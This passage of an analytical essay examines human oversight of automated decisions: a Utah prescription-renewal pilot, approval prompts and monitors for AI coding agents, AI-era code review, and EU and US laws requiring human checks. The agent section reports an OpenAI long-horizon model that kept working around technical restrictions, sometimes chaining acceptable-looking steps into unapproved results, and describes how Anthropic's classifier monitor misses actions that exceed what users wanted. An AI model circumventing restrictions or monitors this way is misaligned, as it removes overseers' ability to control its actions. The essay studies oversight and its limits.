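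Testers could simulate patients who take apixaban and mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, to see whether the software escalates. They could run thousands of such conversations without endangering anyone, including combinations that might come up once a year in a real clinic. This would test the questions as well as the physicians' review, but only for dangers the testers had thought of. To find other dangers, the state would need to track patients' outcomes, for example by comparing hospital admissions after automated and ordinary renewals.

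### Choosing a threshold

A regulator could set the highest rate of serious error it will accept, *r*, and require about 3/(*rc*) clean cases before reducing review, where *c* is the catch rate. It should also decide in advance how to respond if reviewers find an error. One serious error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. With one error in 250 cases and a catch rate of 60%, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 3.2% instead of 2%. A regulator that ignores such errors, or restarts the count after each one until it gets a clean run, will be too confident that the rate is below *r*.

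The case for restarting the count is stronger when the company changes the software. If Doctronic tunes its system to escalate less, the earlier cases are evidence about a more cautious version than the one in use.

Demanding proof of an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for every drug would be unreasonable. Doctors also make mistakes with renewals, though nobody has measured their error rate for this comparison, and delays that leave patients without medicine cause harm. The office cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Difficulty getting refills accounts for only part of that figure, and the pilot has not yet shown that it helps.

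Another drawback of prior review is that physicians question some good renewals, about 6% of them on the favourable reading of the first results. If physicians also catch 60% of wrong renewals, prior review would break even when about 9% of renewals are wrong. That calculation assumes that a needless request for a lab test does as much harm as a wrong renewal. If a wrong renewal does ten times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 1%, and for a blood thinner it might be much lower still.

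The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the drug. A physician's check of a vitamin D renewal may not be worth the delay even now, whereas 250 cases are too few for apixaban. The amended agreement requires 250 cases for every group. If the groups follow the classes on the drug list, they would mix very different risks, because the class for inflammation and pain contains both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid. Good results with cetirizine could then help release prednisone from prior review, although the special rules for steroids would limit the harm.

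Utah has partly adapted a later pilot to its level of risk. Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 in weekly batches, then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, or 5% if they catch only 60% of errors, but the likely side effects are redness and peeling. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews, which addresses a main weakness in Doctronic's data.

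Doctronic has stayed in phase one much longer than the phase's original limit of 250 patients might suggest. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that physicians still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. The agreement was due to expire late that month, and the office said it would have to decide whether to extend it.

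## Programmers reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, write code and run commands. A programmer who uses one has to oversee a long series of actions as well as the finished work, whereas Utah's physicians judge one decision at a time, whether to renew a prescription. The programmer can do two kinds of prior review, which catch different mistakes: checking each action before the agent takes it, and reviewing the finished code before it becomes part of the product.

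Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A programmer asks an agent to add this rule to the website and tidy up old branches, which are separate copies of the code that people work on before combining them. The agent prepares a command that would delete a colleague's unfinished branch from the company's server. It also writes the rule as "total > 50", so a customer who spends exactly £50 has to pay for delivery.

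An approval prompt gives the programmer a chance to stop a deletion, because the agent shows the command and waits for an answer before running it. A review of the finished code would come too late, and the command would not appear in the code.

The error in the delivery rule is much harder to catch with a prompt, because the agent asks to edit the pricing file, which is what the programmer wanted. A colleague has a better chance of noticing it in the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code. Automated tests will miss it if they try only orders of £40 and £60.

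### What approval prompts catch

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop looking closely at what they approve.

Like an override count, this figure doesn't measure the catch rate. Most actions are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would accept most prompts.

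Anthropic responded by offering an "auto mode", in which another model decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit the project without this check, partly because programmers can review the edits later. If auto mode worked as intended, it would therefore stop the deletion, but it would never examine the delivery rule.

The model that replaces the human approver works in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Both see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway them. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

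| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

This check catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. If both kinds of error did equal harm, it would break even when about one action in 200 is dangerous. Wrongly approving an action does more harm, though, because the agent may delete a database, whereas a wrongly blocked agent usually just tries another approach. If missing a dangerous action does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the check is worthwhile even when only one action in 20,000 is dangerous.

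With 52 cases, the true figure behind the 17% could be from about 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model labelled the action as dangerous but also, wrongly, as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the history of the shared code.

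Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully. It did not measure how many of the 52 actions a typical user would have stopped, so it is unclear how many users are that careful.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and on 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

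People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

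Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent's work and intervene when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of attention, because people become less vigilant during monitoring tasks like reading hundreds of harmless commands. A programmer who skips those commands may have more attention for the few that matter.

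The figures are also compatible with growing complacency. A user who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 15. At interruption rates of 5% and 9% of turns, the new user would stop the agent once per 100 actions and the experienced user 0.6 times. Anthropic did not publish a rate per action.

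Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasized the increase less than Anthropic did, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

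Experienced users may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Anthropic suggests other explanations too, including that experienced users take on harder tasks and that new users see the prompts because they are the default.

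A researcher would need to know what share of unwanted actions each group stopped in order to distinguish skill from complacency. An employer could measure this by planting harmless but unauthorised actions in a test project, much as airports plant images of weapons in baggage scans.

Human involvement was also less common on more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

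Anthropic studied its own product, used its own model to sort the data, and for privacy reasons could not check the underlying records by hand. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The conclusion may be right, but the study did not measure safety benefits.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions from outside the company, reaches the less optimistic conclusion that "autonomy is outpacing oversight". An automated scanner found security weaknesses about 3.8 times as often in code that users had left almost entirely to the agent as in code written by people alone. Users may have left different kinds of projects to the agent, which could explain part of the gap.

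The two studies also give different impressions of how well agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while *SWE-chat* found that agents rarely signal uncertainty. Both findings can be true, because an agent may ask which of two designs the user prefers without mentioning that its delivery rule might be wrong.

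### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as created by AI. The researchers attribute only part of the increase to the tools. In their preferred comparison, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, AI use accounts for a rise to about 1.46 times the earlier output. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

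The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows how much more code went through without human review:

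| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Approvals without comment are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many silently, which suggests that careful review didn't keep pace with the number of pull requests.

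AI-labelled pull requests got at least as much scrutiny as others from the same developer in the same month. They were about as likely to have a human review, received about 9% more human comments after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Scrutiny declined across the whole company, where everybody had more code to review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable use of AI, but reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though a maintainer can read code without leaving a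 comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that many such studies use the same dataset but reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and effort, depending on which agents and projects they include.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate was roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the weaker human review had let through much more broken code, reverts should have risen. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

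The revert rate doesn't show that quality stayed the same, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Nobody may notice the mistake in the shop's delivery rule for months, since the site works and most orders don't come to exactly £50. When a customer complains, a programmer will probably correct one character in a new pull request, and the mistake won't count towards the revert rate.

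Total harm can also grow while the revert rate stays constant. If 1% of pull requests need reverting, 1,000 pull requests bring ten faulty changes into the product, and 3,100 bring in 31.

The evidence from bug fixes is less reassuring than the evidence from reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature there. But the researchers had no data on which files each fix changed, so a fix may have been unrelated to the earlier change.

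None of these measures covers maintainability. Code that works today can be so tangled that the next programmer takes twice as long to change it.

### Whether reviewers find the mistakes

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with code written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and about 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human-written one. About 55% said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would give them enough evidence to approve AI-written code.

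With a long queue, reviewers may not work the way they say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers did not score how many faults participants found.

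Rahman and colleagues describe a larger experiment, by Singh and colleagues, that comes closer to measuring errors. It asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision, which was sometimes wrong, and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. The stated author had no clear effect. More complex code made developers more likely to accept a wrong revision. This matters at He and colleagues' company, where the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

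Both experiments varied what reviewers believed about the author, so they cannot show whether AI mistakes are easier or harder to spot than a person's. Researchers could measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting agents' real errors in code under review. Without such a test, the estimates from radiology and baggage screening only suggest that this share could be low.

### Automated reviewers

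Researchers have better measurements of automated reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected pull requests with known bugs and asked AI agents to review them. Their 1,000 public tasks come from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only afterwards.

The best agent's five most serious comments identified 71.9% of the bugs, compared with a best result of 47.7% five months earlier. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered later. On another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

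The study doesn't say whether agents are better reviewers than people, because it selected the bugs according to whether people had caught them. It does suggest that the two find different bugs. Here is what the agent's rates would imply for 100 bugs, depending on how many of them people would catch:

| Caught by people alone | Caught by the agent alone | Caught by both together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 71 |
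| 50 | 72 | 82 |
| 80 | 77 | 93 |

If people catch 80 of the 100 bugs, replacing them with the agent would let slightly more bugs through, but using both would cut the number missed from 20 to 7. If people catch only 20, the agent finds nearly all the bugs that are caught.

The last column assumes that people review as carefully with the agent's comments as without them, but they may not. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and saved no time. A line of code without an AI comment may look safer than it is, as an unmarked mammogram may.

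The agents' figures also leave out false alarms. An agent that lists five problems, one of them the known bug, scores a success even if the other four are not real. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, so the false override rate remains unknown.

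A further problem may arise when AI both writes and reviews the code. The known bugs in Yang and colleagues' tasks date from as early as 2015, so many of them are human mistakes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share weaknesses if they rely on related models or training data. An agent that takes "over £50" and "£50 or more" to mean the same thing could write the wrong delivery rule and then approve it. The paper proposes planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the AI author, a related model or an unrelated one, but its own data can't show whether AI authors and reviewers share weaknesses.

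*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that organisations should stop having people routinely review agents' code. It says that people come to approve this code without properly checking it, and that their reviews slow everyone down. Instead, an independent agent should review the code and call in a person when it is uncertain or the change is risky. Reviews became thinner at He and colleagues' company, which gives this argument some support. But the proposed system would miss mistakes that the reviewing agent makes confidently, unless people also check a sample of the code that no agent has flagged. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some agents accepted misleading descriptions of the change they were reviewing.

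### From single steps to whole sequences

Another weakness of approval prompts is that even a programmer who reads them carefully may approve requests that each seem reasonable but are harmful together. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of an error. It copies some customer records into a temporary folder, compresses the folder into a file called "debug.zip", and an hour later asks to upload "debug.zip" to a file-sharing site so that a colleague can look at it. Together, these steps would put customers' data on an outside website, and the programmer can catch this only by remembering or checking what went into the file.

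The longer an agent works, the more such sequences are possible. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. Nobody can sensibly approve every command in a session that lasts days. The alternative is to monitor the whole sequence of actions and ask what it is leading to.

OpenAI turned to this kind of monitoring after its usual checks had failed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Some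 of its safeguards examined one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added an automated monitor that follows the model's actions throughout a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether it should continue. OpenAI gave users a clearer view of what the model had done, then restored limited access.

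Most organisations in the earlier cases hoped to reduce checking as they gained experience, but OpenAI increased it because real use had shown that the model could fail in ways its tests did not cover. This was fairly easy because only some of its staff had access and OpenAI was already monitoring their use. A pause would have been much more expensive for a company that had sold the model to thousands of customers.

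The evidence that the new safeguards work is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so some of them may not have tested the monitor. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. Outsiders don't know how many sessions this covers, so they can't use the rule of three to calculate how common such failures could still be.

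The monitor also brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Its first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. If most alerts are false, users may start to resume sessions without looking closely, but a less sensitive monitor may miss more real problems.

Monitoring a trajectory can also be too slow. The monitor may need several steps to recognise where a sequence is heading, and by then the agent may have sent an email or deleted a file. Anthropic's data suggest that asking for approval only before irreversible actions could cover such cases without overwhelming people, since its model classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. But the agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and one that mistakes a shared branch for its own might delete it without asking.

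## European and American rules that require a human check

A programmer who trusts a coding agent can turn off its approval prompts, but a bank that uses software to decide on loans in the EU has less freedom. European law gives applicants a right to human involvement, however accurate the software is. Laws like this rarely say when the duty ends. Whether it should end once a system has proved reliable depends on the purpose of the human check.

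If human review is only meant to correct errors, requiring it permanently can eventually do harm, because once an algorithm's error rate falls below the break-even point, the checker adds more mistakes than they remove. Utah's waiver for Doctronic accounts for this with a planned reduction in review. Most legal requirements for review include no such reduction, and some people think they shouldn't, because a person may deserve a human decision even when a machine would decide more accurately.

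### Article 14 of the AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

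The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A company could therefore argue that a system with a long, good record needs lighter checking, but the duty still applies however good the record is.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the company to enable checkers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since errors planted in a language model's output misled even physicians who had taken a long course on AI. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure what share of errors checkers catch. A court might decide that "effective" oversight requires such evidence, but the text leaves this open.

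The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of false matches and they make their mistakes independently, 16% of false matches get past both. They will also reject more true matches than one person would, about 4% if each rejects 2%. The second check helps less if both people struggle with the same blurred photograph, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

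EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, so there is no evidence of how well Article 14 works. An amendment described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first were due to start. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

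### When a human decision is only nominal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The main rule calls for a human to be involved before the decision, but under these two exceptions human review can come afterwards, if the person asks for it.

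A company could evade a rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection regulators had already said in guidelines that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* therefore overstated the gap when it criticized the absence of any guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the fact. But the guidelines don't explain how an outsider could tell a token gesture from a careful review that ends in agreement.

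The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It refused to reveal how it weighted her data, and argued that it only supplied scores while the lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Accepting SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the lender had a human decision-maker but did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

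Under the judgment, the test is how much the score influences the outcome, which is a better test than whether an employee signed the form. But the judgment sets no limit on that influence, and influence is hard to measure. If bank staff follow 98% of scores, they may be deferring to the software, or they may have reached the same view from the applicant's file.

An experiment can separate these explanations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested whether the choice between two models' scores affected decisions in selective college admissions, and found no systematic effect. A lender could run a similar test by showing staff scores from two equally good models. If decisions changed with the score, the human role would look nominal. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence of a meaningful check, because staff who ignore the score may not be correcting its mistakes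 either. The study makes the same point about its own reviewers.

### California's law on firing

In September 2026 California's governor signed a law, effective 1 July 2027, on software that employers use to discipline and fire people. It would be the first such law in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

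The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or firing someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The worker must also receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

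The weak point is that the reviewer may seek corroboration in the data that went into the system instead of in witness interviews, personnel files or the worker's output. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks for an hour and the software records an hour of idleness. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will see the same idle hour and may confirm the firing, without hearing from the supervisor that the scanner was broken. Michigan's investigators had the same problem when they checked fraud findings against averaged wages.

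An earlier draft would have dealt with this better. It required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis from June 2026, but the final statute omits the phrase. Legislators also removed a worker's right to sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can still enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

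The statute doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the software's score was only one factor among several. But in a civil action over these rules, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that claim. The law has no exception for software that has proved accurate, and the duty has no end date.

### Whether the required checker can do the job

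*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Ten of them concern criminal justice risk scores or Allegheny County's screening tool. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise that staff may use their discretion. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

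Green argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that most people lack, and later studies give him some support. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well people had performed. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest errors. The gap is small, but for their checking to be a useful safeguard, participants would have had to adjust the worst estimates more often than the others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied real bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

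The remaining 10% of those judges did better, and Allegheny's call workers often corrected for scores that were too low. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. But a law that only requires a human check doesn't distinguish between good judges and bad ones.

Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. Suppose an agency's staff get 10% of decisions wrong when working alone, and a vendor offers an algorithm that gets 20% wrong. The agency would normally reject the algorithm, but it may go ahead if the law allows the algorithm as long as somebody checks it. If the checker catches 20% of the algorithm's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions, 17.6% of the final decisions are wrong. The public is worse off than before, and the agency and the vendor can blame the checker for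 mistakes.

Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. Allegheny's results are compatible with this proposal because an agency could submit that sort of evidence.

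Such evidence is hard to get before deployment. A silent trial measures the algorithm but not its checkers. An agency could give staff old cases with planted errors, as researchers have done with radiologists, but staff may be more careful in a test than after many hours of real work. Green's rule would therefore work better if approval had to be renewed after the agency had measured the share of errors its staff catch in live use.

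Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers for adding a person to algorithmic decisions without considering how the person and the machine will work together. They take no position on whether humans or algorithms should make a given decision. They recommend that a law state the person's role and then regulate the whole system, including the technology, the people and the organisation around them. They use the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example".

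A rule requiring a trained safety driver would have made no difference in the Tempe crash, because Uber already had one. A rule for the whole system could have covered the one-second braking delay, the lack of a second person in the car and the videos of drivers that supervisors seldom watched. The Michigan settlement was closer to this approach, because it dealt with wage records and notices as well as staff review. But such rules need regulators who understand each industry, while almost any legislature can write a rule requiring a human to review the decision.

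### Reasons other than accuracy

Someone could accept all of Green's evidence and still want a person to decide. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score may want somebody to listen to him, give reasons he can answer and take responsibility for the result. He gets none of these from a score, even one that is right 99% of the time. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms change the nature of decisions about people, so comparing error rates leaves something out. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, though he concedes that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

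On this view the duty should remain even when the algorithm becomes reliable, but some people would be worse off as a result. If human parole decisions kept 30 more harmless people in prison per 1,000 cases than the algorithm would, those 30 would stay in prison so that everyone else could have a human hearing, and some of them would surely have preferred the algorithm.

The argument also does not support much of the checking that laws now produce. An official who approves a score in 20 seconds, without meeting the person or giving reasons, does not treat that person with much dignity. An appeal may do this better. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose bringing in human experts through an appeals process. People who want a hearing could then get one without the organisation needing a person to look at every case. But people must know about the decision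 and be able to challenge it. In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings.

### Letting people override only the refusals

In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) say they think most human overrides are mistakes, but they defend overrides because some of these mistakes produce data the algorithm needs.

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose software approves 700 and rejects 300, and staff override 30 approvals and 30 rejections.

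| Software's decision | Staff's decision | Applicants | Does the lender see whether they repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 670 | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | 30 | No |
| Reject | Approve | 30 | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | 270 | No |

The lender sees an extra outcome when staff approve someone the software rejected, and loses one when they reject someone the software approved. Copus and colleagues therefore propose letting people override only denials. The lender would then see 730 outcomes, including 30 from applicants the software rejected.

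Those 30 matter because the software may be wrong about the whole group. Suppose it predicts that 20% of the people it rejects would default, but the economy has improved and the true figure is now 10%. Without overrides, the lender could go on rejecting them for years without finding out. With overrides, it might see three defaults among the 30 loans. That alone is weak evidence, since three or fewer defaults would happen about one time in eight even if the 20% were right. But after ten such rounds, 30 defaults in 300 loans would be very hard to explain as luck, and the lender could retrain the software.

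The researchers tested the idea on parole, credit and law school admissions data by simulating human overrides of the algorithm's denials. In all three settings, the overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the new data. The simulations show what overrides could contribute if people made them as the researchers assumed.

Real staff might choose differently, for example by approving only the rejected applicants who seem most trustworthy in person. Those applicants' good repayment record would then be weak evidence about the other 270. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual statistical corrections assume every kind of case has some real chance of being observed, which fails if experts always refuse certain people. Inconsistent decisions are more useful here. Cowgill (2019) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans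 and Machines* that noisy human choices act a little like an experiment. The overrides most useful for training may therefore be the least skilled ones. A lender that mainly wanted data would do better to approve a small random share of rejected applicants.

Parole sometimes offers another source of evidence, because most prisoners leave eventually. Laqueur and Copus (2024), in *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, checked their model partly on people whom New York's parole board had refused and who left prison after their sentences expired. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests. People released later are older and may have changed, so what they do after release is an imperfect guide to what they would have done if paroled.

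The proposal fits some existing law quite well. People use Article 22 mainly to contest refusals, and California requires corroboration when an employer disciplines or fires someone, not when it keeps them. The proposal also gives a reason to continue some checking after an algorithm has a good record, because that record may cover only the people the algorithm approved.

The rule's main danger is that nobody could stop a harmful approval. In lending, a bad approval mostly harms the lender and the borrower. In parole, it may lead to a crime against someone else, and learning from the crime afterwards does not help the victim. For Doctronic the rule would be backwards, since physicians would review the renewals that the software refused, while a dangerous renewal of a blood thinner would go straight to the pharmacy.
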